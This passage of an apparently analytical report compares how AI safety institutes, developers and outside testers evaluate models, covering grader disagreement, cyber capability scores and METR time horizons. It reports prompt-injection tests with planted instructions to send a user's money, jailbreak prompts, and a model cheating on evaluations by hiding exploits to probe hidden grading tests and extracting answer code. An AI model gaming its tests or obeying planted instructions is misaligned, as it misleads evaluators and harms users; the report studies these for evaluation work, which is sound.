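That exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards more than capabilities. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The members translated over 6,000 prompts. A third language model marked whether each response was acceptable, and then human annotators at the institutes marked the responses in their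 own languages.

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, the part of the exercise most like an interlaboratory comparison. The results are not in the report's chapter on methodological findings or in the February 2025 summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

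UK AISI also tested Mistral Large's hacking ability on Cybench and a French benchmark, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages. Other members helped read the logs. The February summary reports no scores, and because only one institute ran the model, there were no results to compare between institutes. The main lesson was that agreeing on prompts and scaffold beforehand and using one framework, UK AISI's Inspect, saved members much of the reconciling they had needed to do in November.

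### How often automated graders disagree with people

The model that marked the responses (the "judge") disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These errors are large compared with the gaps between languages that the exercise was trying to measure. In every language, the share of acceptable responses was within roughly 10 to 15 points of the share in English, so an institute that relied on the judge for Japanese could have missed a real gap or found one that didn't exist.

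The judge's most common error was accepting a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. It could also miss things that a person would see at once. In one French test, the model had instructions to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but gave it away by adding that it was not "Delta012", and the judge concluded that the model had kept the secret. In Farsi, the judge often failed to notice a refusal unless it came at the start of the response.

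The human marks are also an imperfect reference. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Cantonese annotator, who worked in Canada, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer described anything illegal there because the copyright had expired. A disagreement rate of 18.9% therefore includes some human error and some differences of interpretation.

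The July 2025 exercise was harder to grade because the graders had to assess everything an agent had done, including its reasoning and use of tools. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were openly harmful requests, such as creating a fake identity. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or website containing a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average.

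Errors like these can cancel out in a total. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, include a chapter in which the Japanese institute compared its own marks with those of one judge. Converting its percentages back into tasks, the human annotators passed the larger agent on 88 of the 156 English tasks (56%), and so did the judge. But they passed different ones:

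| English tasks, larger agent | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud (64 tasks) | 58% | 75% |
| Harmful request, private information (29) | 31% | 45% |
| Planted instruction, fraud (13) | 31% | 23% |
| Planted instruction, private information (25) | 84% | 28% |
| Harmless but risky request (25) | 68% | 68% |

This judge's errors cancelled out, so it would have looked perfectly accurate to anyone who compared only the totals. But the errors did not cancel for the smaller agent, which the judge passed on 46% of tasks and people passed on 26%.

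Comparing Japan's pass rates with Australia's gives a rough estimate of how often people disagreed with each other. Both sets of rates cover the same English outputs, and Australia's seem to come from a shared set of marks that Singapore drew up and other institutes checked. Across the two agents and five types of task, the rates are identical in five of the ten cases and one task apart in four. The exception is the smaller agent's handling of harmless but risky requests, where Japan passed seven of 25 and Australia's figures imply three. According to Australia's chapter, most of that agent's failures were due to tools that didn't work, and Seah and colleagues note that annotators differed in how readily they marked such cases as impossible to assess.

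The two sets of human marks differ on at least eight of the 312 outputs, or about 2.6%. The true number could be higher because opposite disagreements within a category would cancel out. The annotators had also discussed the criteria together, which may have made them agree more. Even so, the gap between people looks much smaller than the gap between people and judges.

Overall pass rates also depend on how institutes count the unassessable cases. The larger agent's English pass rate is 60% in France's chapter and 57% in Canada's. France's figures for individual task types match Australia's, which work out to 57% overall, so France probably left the unassessable cases out of the total.

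### Hacking agents and their settings

The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that its AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran the tests in the July 2025 hacking strand. They tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F in the report, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on 79 easier hacking tasks from InterCode. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. Each institute then varied different settings and kept the others fixed.

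| Setting | Variation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Prompt | Extra reasoning instructions, or step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Token limit | 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no additional successes |
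| Attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tool | Slightly lower scores |

The institutes fitted a statistical model to all the results to separate the effects of the settings from those of the AI models and benchmarks. Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only for Model E. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. In the prompt experiment's baseline, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench.

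I'd be careful about concluding that settings hardly matter, though. The report warns that its confidence intervals are wide. The drops of five or six points on InterCode were indistinguishable from chance in the statistical model, but they were about as large as the GSM8K gap that three institutes had thought worth debugging. Both models were also so weak on Cybench that a better prompt or a larger budget could do little to help. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a low token limit could hold back more capable models.

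The tool results also depend on the generous token budget. Without the Python tool, the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. But on InterCode, Model E then used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. An evaluator with a much smaller budget might have seen much lower scores.

The report contradicts itself about which model got worse as the temperature rose. The detailed results say several times that it was Model E, but the list of key findings, which UK AISI's summary repeats, says it was Model F. The detailed results are probably right. They also offer a reason for the difference between the models: Model F ran with two additional sampling settings that limited how unusual its output could get. So two institutes could both report "temperature 1.0" and still have run a model under different conditions.

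### What the transcripts revealed

When the institutes read the logs, they found signs that some failures came from faults in the test environment rather than a lack of ability. On InterCode, they searched for phrases that suggest a fault, such as "Service unavailable", and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task that required a file from the internet. The agents' environment couldn't find the website, though a person could download the file with an ordinary browser.

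Another task's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. InterCode has 790 attempts per model, so a version with the correct file name could raise a model's score by up to roughly half a percentage point. That difference is trivial, but ten such errors could change a score by as much as the prompts did.

An automated scan also flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard InterCode tasks, and in very few easy ones. But "hard" here means that the models usually failed, so some of these tasks may have been hard because the environment was broken. Agents may also try to download extra software only when they're already stuck, in which case the access problems would result from the tasks' difficulty rather than cause it. The report says that the tasks affected by faults were still solvable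 by other routes and that the models' success rates may be underestimates.

The two models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed baseline runs. Model E almost never gave up, but it got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning in 55% of its runs and used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. To find the most these models could do, an evaluator would need to discourage Model F from quitting and get Model E to try something new, and one standard scaffold would probably not do both.

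### Same code, same faults

The institutes caught Singapore's GSM8K problem in November 2024 because three teams had set up the test separately and got different answers. By July 2025 they were sharing much more, with all three hacking teams working from one baseline and using CAISI's implementation of Cybench, including its agents. This makes any remaining difference easier to interpret, but a fault common to every team's setup, such as the one in CVE-Bench's grader, won't show up as a difference in scores. If three institutes had run InterCode, they would all have given their agents the wrong file name.

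Readers can't tell how closely the three institutes' results matched, because the report breaks down its hacking results by model and setting but not by institute. A proper interlaboratory comparison would publish each institute's baseline separately. It would also need at least one round in which the institutes set up the test independently from the same written instructions, as an outsider repeating a developer's evaluation would have to do.

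None of the exercises set a capability threshold or asked the institutes whether a model had crossed one. The hacking tasks were mostly public, the models were well behind the best available at the time, and no exercise covered biological weapons or autonomous AI research. The exercises are therefore decent evidence that institutes can find and fix differences in how they run a test, but poor evidence about how often institutes would agree that a model is dangerous.

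The network doesn't seem to have run a fourth exercise. According to NIST, members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on good practice for automated evaluations. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a later meeting in Seoul and the network's first completed guidance document, on making evaluations comparable, but mentions no new joint test. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

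## Do developers and outside testers agree about cyber capability?

A developer and the few outsiders with early access to a leading model each run their own tasks, unlike the network's institutes, which shared one test. Four models from 2026 had enough testers to compare: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a long safety report released with the model. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also summarize tests by UK AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking ability. The GPT-5.5 card summarizes tests by CAISI as well. For these two models, the table below gives the outside testers' results as OpenAI summarized them. The Mythos Preview results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and, for a later version, AISI's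 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

A dash marks a gap, and doesn't mean that the tester did no such work.

| Model and tester | Tasks | Scaffold | Budget | Safeguards | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview:** UK AISI, April | Expert hacking tasks; The Last Ones | — | 50M tokens per attempt; 100M on The Last Ones | — | 73%; 3 of 10 | Can attack small, weakly defended networks |
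| UK AISI, May (later version) | The Last Ones; Cooling Tower | — | Up to 100M tokens | — | 6 of 10; 3 of 10 | — |
| Anthropic, CAISI, Irregular | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| **GPT-5.5:** OpenAI | 15 simulated networks; flaws in real software | Research scaffold for real software | 16 attempts per network; multi-day runs on real software | — | 14 of 15; no complete exploit | High, below Critical |
| UK AISI | Expert hacking tasks; The Last Ones | — | 50M tokens per attempt; 100M on The Last Ones | Had a version with fewer refusals | 90.5% (Pass@5); 1 of 10 | May be able to attack small, weakly defended networks |
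| CAISI | Capture the flag; finding vulnerabilities; probing by experts | — | — | Had a version with fewer refusals | — | Better than earlier GPT models |
| Irregular | CyScenarioBench | — | — | — | 7 of 11 | Significant help to novices and the moderately skilled |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol:** OpenAI | Flaws in real software | Research scaffold | Multi-day runs | — | No complete exploit | High, below Critical |
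| UK AISI | Expert hacking tasks; The Last Ones | — | — | — | 95%; 7 of 10 | Can attack small, weakly defended networks |
| Irregular | FrontierCyber; CyScenarioBench | Irregular's own | — | — | 19 of 197; 7 of 11 | Level with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger |
| CAISI | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| **GPT-6 Astra:** OpenAI | ExploitBench; hardened browser and operating system | — | 5 attempts (ExploitBench) | Reduced, as for approved defenders | 100%; working exploits | Critical |
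| Irregular | FrontierCyber; CyScenarioBench | — | — | — | 86 of 226; 9 of 10 | Meaningful risk, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| UK AISI, CAISI | — | — | — | — | — | — |

As far as the descriptions show, no two testers gave the same model the same set of tasks, so the table has no case of an outsider rerunning a developer's cyber test. The safeguards also varied. CAISI's experts probed the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to a version with fewer refusals only when the launch version refused them. OpenAI tested Astra with the access it plans to give security professionals, not with the default settings. A tester without the less restricted version could easily underestimate a model's cyber capability.

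### The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known hacking test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must chain many steps into a full attack. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. UK AISI records how many steps each attempt completes and how many attempts complete all 32.

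Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate doubled. If both checkpoints were equally capable and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). To meet the usual 5% standard, the newer checkpoint would have had to succeed nine times out of ten. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% would require between 40 and 50 attempts per checkpoint.

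The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, and the April checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. Together with the 3 and 6, this result makes it probable that the newer checkpoint is better, though nobody can say by how much.

GPT-5.5 has three different published scores on this range:

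| Published in | GPT-5.5 | Chance of so large a gap to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 of 10, if the two models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card | 1 of 10 | 2% |
| AISI's May post | 3 of 10 | 18% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card | 2 of 10 | 7% |

None of the three publications explains why the score changed. UK AISI may have rerun the test, used another version of the model or recounted. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 out of 10 could easily come from the same underlying success rate, so the differences aren't a sign of a mistake. But the choice of score affects the conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose improvement is statistically significant compared with 1 out of 10 but not with 3 out of 10.

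### Scores that look comparable and aren't

OpenAI also has cyber ranges, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of its 15 scenarios (93%). In the same card, UK AISI's result was one completion of The Last Ones in ten attempts and no completions of Cooling Tower. A reader comparing these figures might think OpenAI had found far more capability than UK AISI.

Most of the gap comes from the scoring rule and the difficulty of the scenarios. OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. By that rule, GPT-5.5 also passed The Last Ones, and its UK score would be one range out of two. OpenAI's scenarios also seem easier, since GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 but never finished The Last Ones. The rule is also noisy, because a single run can change a result. GPT-5.4 failed Firewall Evasion, which both its predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex, and its successor passed.

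Irregular's results show how much a score can move when the tester stays the same. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real, current software and devices. When Irregular tested Astra, it gave Sol's score as 34 of 226. The overall success rate had gone from about 10% to 15%, and on the challenges Irregular labels "hard" it had gone from 5% to 17%. Irregular says it compared Astra and Sol on one "snapshot" of the benchmark, so the set of challenges had probably changed since the earlier test. The new scores were lower on Irregular's short, single-skill tasks:

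| GPT-5.6 Sol, average success | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card | Irregular's Astra post |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 98% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 91% | 85% |
| Evading detection | 56% | 51% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 28% | 27% |

These differences are one to six points, about the same size as those the international network found when three institutes ran the same school maths test. Comparing Sol's FrontierCyber score from the older card with Astra's from the newer post gives a rise from 10% to 38%, while Irregular's like-for-like figures give a rise from 15% to 38%.

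OpenAI also changed how it measures cyber capability. Between the Sol and Astra cards, it adopted a scoring rule for ExploitBench that gives slightly higher scores, and it changed the grader for SEC-bench Pro after finding that the public one couldn't reliably identify which flaw an exploit had used. It also retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench because the best models had saturated them. GPT-5.5's CVE-Bench scores may include some false successes because OpenAI used version 1.0, which predates the release that closed the grader's loopholes.

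ExploitBench has a similar problem. It gives a model known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have seen these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and got full marks for using that. OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. An outside tester who reran the public ExploitBench would presumably also get 100%, including any inflation from Astra's training.

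### Rankings agree on the order but not on the size of the steps

In the published comparisons here, no newer OpenAI model did clearly worse than an older one on hacking overall. UK AISI, CAISI and Irregular all found GPT-5.5 stronger than the OpenAI models they compared it with, and OpenAI and Irregular both put Astra well ahead of Sol. The testers used different tasks, which makes their agreement more convincing.

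Evaluators disagree about the size of some capability gains. UK AISI found Sol stronger than GPT-5.5. Sol completed The Last Ones 7 times and GPT-5.5 completed it twice. Irregular found Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or only slightly stronger. Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models solved 7 of 11 scenarios on CyScenarioBench.

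Differences between the tests explain some of this. UK AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, so they mainly test whether a model can keep a long attack going. Many FrontierCyber challenges require the model to find a new weakness in a real product. A model that became more persistent but little better at finding new weaknesses would improve on UK AISI's ranges but barely on FrontierCyber. However, CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, and Sol gained only about three points there, which weakens this explanation. Given the 7% figure above, some of UK AISI's gap may be luck.

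The testers also described GPT-5.5's arrival differently. CAISI's experts, who worked with the model by hand, saw a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex. UK AISI later counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it had seen since testing began, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These statements can both be true. An expert who guides a model step by step supplies the planning that an unattended agent has to do for itself, so an improvement in autonomy will hardly be visible in the expert's sessions. (CAISI's automatic tests, which have no published scores in the card, did put GPT-5.5 ahead of earlier GPT models.)

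One tester's ranking of models can depend on the measure. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had the highest Pass@5 of any model the institute had tested, at 90.5% (± 12.9), but only the second-highest Pass@1, at 66.7% (± 15.9). Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 73% of its attempts, presumably had the highest Pass@1. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these tasks but within the margin of error, and that judgment seems right.

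### How far behind are the Chinese open-weight models?

CAISI and UK AISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, and both reported the result as a time lag behind the leading closed models. The developer's own data imply a third figure.

| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro resembles | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported scores, as CAISI reads them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
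| UK AISI, separate hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | Weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, five domains together | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The figures measure different things. CAISI combined results from five equally weighted domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method, which comes from school testing, gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. CAISI fits these values to all the results at once and converts them to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and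 GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI calculates the lag in months by comparing such scores with those of earlier US models.

Only one of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation tests hacking. V4 Pro scored 32% on it, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the benchmark's 285 challenges and used the statistical model to estimate the rest. So CAISI's 8-month figure is weak evidence about cyber in particular, and it doesn't contradict UK AISI's 5 months.

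UK AISI measured only hacking, using 70 separate tasks with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It summarized the lag of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, as 4 to 7 months. Both ends of that span come from GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks and Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. V4 Pro did worse than the summary suggests. On The Last Ones, it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the best model at hacking even then. UK AISI's result for V4 Pro on long attacks is therefore close to CAISI's general figure. UK AISI considers its cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones, weaker evidence than the separate tasks because there are fewer of them. It also says it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them.

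The main disagreement is between the two institutes and DeepSeek. Both institutes found V4 Pro weaker than Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek reported roughly equal results for the two. Errors in running the model probably don't explain the difference, because CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This is the only case in these comparisons where an outside tester ran a developer's test and got the developer's result, though it isn't a cyber test.

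The choice of benchmarks is the more likely cause. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, one point behind Opus 4.6, and was five points ahead on a set of competition maths problems. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones that made V4 Pro look weak. Its scores could still favour US models if its simple scaffold suited them better, and CAISI notes that its results on one public coding benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. But UK AISI reached a similar ranking with its own private tasks, which makes the scaffold a less convincing explanation. The two institutes also jointly ranked Kimi K3 well behind the leading US models.

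### Is Astra "Critical"?

OpenAI sorts hacking ability into levels, and the top two are High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. Hardened systems are ones that someone has taken serious steps to protect.

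OpenAI rated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability. Its main evidence against a Critical rating was VulnLMP, a test in which the models searched real, widely used software for flaws over several days. Both found promising leads, but neither produced a complete working exploit on its own. UK AISI's verdicts on the two models are compatible with OpenAI's ratings, but they could hardly have contradicted them, because they cover only small, weakly secured networks that the attacker has already entered. Critical concerns hardened targets, so a model could finish The Last Ones in ten out of ten attempts without showing that it had met OpenAI's Critical threshold.

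On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it decided that Astra was Critical. Apart from the benchmarks, the public evidence consists of expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

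Irregular tested Astra too, and reported that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On a literal reading, this conflicts with OpenAI's verdict. Irregular didn't say whether Astra met the threshold, however, and there are several ways in which both accounts could be accurate:

- "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". Neither company's account gives a definition that would settle it.
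- OpenAI's experts may have steered the model towards better leads. That would help to explain the results but weaken the case for Critical, since the first condition excludes human help. OpenAI says Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for some guidance.
- Irregular may have allowed a smaller budget, or tested a version with more refusals.

If the exploits are real and Astra did the work itself, its failures in Irregular's test are weak evidence against its capability, since they may reflect only the limits of the test. But the public evidence covers one browser and one operating system, and the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI may have tested more than it described, but outside readers can't check that or look at the logs to see how much the experts contributed.

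OpenAI also changed its tests between Sol and Astra. It retired VulnLMP, which it had relied on to rule out Critical for Sol, and its published account of the expert-led tests doesn't give a result for Sol. The change in verdict could therefore be due more to the new test than to the new model. The best evidence against this comes from Irregular, an outside tester that ran both models on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber. Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86, and on the long scenarios Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%. These results confirm that Astra is much more capable than Sol, but not that it meets OpenAI's Critical threshold.

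Irregular isn't fully independent of the verdict, since OpenAI counts Irregular's work as part of the assessment. FrontierCyber's difficulty labels may be unreliable, because both Sol and Astra solved a larger share of the "hard" challenges than of the "medium" ones, though neither solved any in the top category.

### Can anyone check the vulnerabilities themselves?

A newly found vulnerability is easier to verify than a benchmark score because the software's maintainers can use a working example to check whether the flaw exists. They can't tell from the example how much of the work the model did.

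Of the outside tests, Irregular's come closest to reproducing OpenAI's claims about finding vulnerabilities. FrontierCyber gives the model a real product and a goal, with no planted flaw. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the product's maker. One let it run commands on a server through a widely used open-source database, and the exploit worked on several versions, including the latest. Another gave it control of a process in a common browser.

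The browser result confirms only part of what OpenAI claimed. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and says that a full attack on an ordinary installation would need another flaw to escape it. OpenAI says Astra did escape the sandbox. If the two browsers had similar protection, Irregular's result is independent evidence for the step before the escape but not for the escape itself.

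Sol's results were less clear-cut. It found serious zero-days in Irregular's tests, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them. This overlap matters when judging how much risk Sol's release added.

No outsider can repeat these searches yet. Irregular and OpenAI are reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, and Irregular has withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems in use. This is responsible, but outsiders must wait for the fixes to check the claims. By then, a later model may have learned the answers from the published reports, and a tester who reran the search with that model couldn't tell whether it had found a flaw or remembered it. A proper reproduction would need the original model, the same version of the software, the same budget, and a tester who hadn't been told where the flaw was.

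## Do they agree about how long a model can work alone and whether it can do AI research?

Several groups write their own hacking tests, but most public figures on autonomy (how much work a model can finish without help) come from one measure, METR's time horizon. Others have either reanalysed METR's data or measured something different, such as how often AI agents finish the jobs a company's researchers give them. Before comparing METR's figures with anyone else's, it helps to know how much they change when only METR's own choices change.

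### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR keeps a suite of software tasks and has skilled people attempt them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate if nobody did. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

p(t) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

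Here t is the task's length, p(t) is the chance that the model completes it, and σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses for its capability scores. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope β determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 2 to the power 1.39/β.

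Both horizons refer to an amount of human labour, not to the time a model can spend working alone. One of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026), listed the second interpretation among the common misreadings. A model with a five-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's first task suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a β of about 0.41 in the formula, so the curve is very flat, and each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. Opus 4.5 would still complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks, but it would fail about one in five 27-minute tasks. A model with the same 50% horizon and twice the slope would have an 80% horizon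 of about an hour and a half.

The 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The 50% figure suits someone who can check the output and try again, while the 80% figure, or a stricter one, suits someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### How far METR's own figures move

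In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes although the model hadn't changed. The estimates for some other models changed more, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 (METR, 2026). Because the estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, the time horizon's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

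The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The long tasks matter most for a strong model, since it solves nearly all the short ones. By February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

Soon after releasing the new suite, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting involving regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise in the data. According to METR (2026), the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, which is below its score on the old suite. According to a machine-written summary by 4o4-ai, METR's note describes the choice of tasks as a much bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical model. The 55% change from the new suite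 and the change of up to 20% from the correction fit that view.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous outsider ErnestScribbler (2026), treats METR's human completion times as uncertain, whereas the original analysis treats them as exact. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people who failed as well as those who succeeded raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some skilled people fail is harder than the average time of those who succeeded suggests. If METR's testers were consistently as fast or slow as the spread in people's speeds allows, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Opus 4.5's 320 minutes could then be anything from about 2 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours.

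*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Using the 228 tasks and results from 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises by a nearly constant amount per doubling elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a model improved at a steady rate, its horizon would rise quickly to about 30 minutes and then seem to slow down.

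### When a model cheats

The largest swing in METR's results came from a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard ReAct scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden grading tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

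METR's analysts then had to decide what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. If the attempts count as successes, Sol passes so many long tasks that the curve reaches 50% far beyond the task lengths the suite can measure, so the horizon is an extrapolation.

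Sol's ranking also depends on the rule for counting cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. Counting the cheating as success would make Sol's horizon more than 20 times as long as Opus 4.6's. The same problem arose earlier with GPT-5.4, which has a horizon of 5.7 hours under the strict rule and 13 hours under the lenient one, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-written news item.

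Counting cheating as failure avoids overstating what a model can do, but it may understate a dangerous capability, because a model that steals the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown whether it can do the task without cheating. Agreeing on how to score cheating wouldn't be enough to make two evaluators' results match, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats. The remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, but testing before release seldom allows enough time for that.

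### Do others find the same rate of growth?

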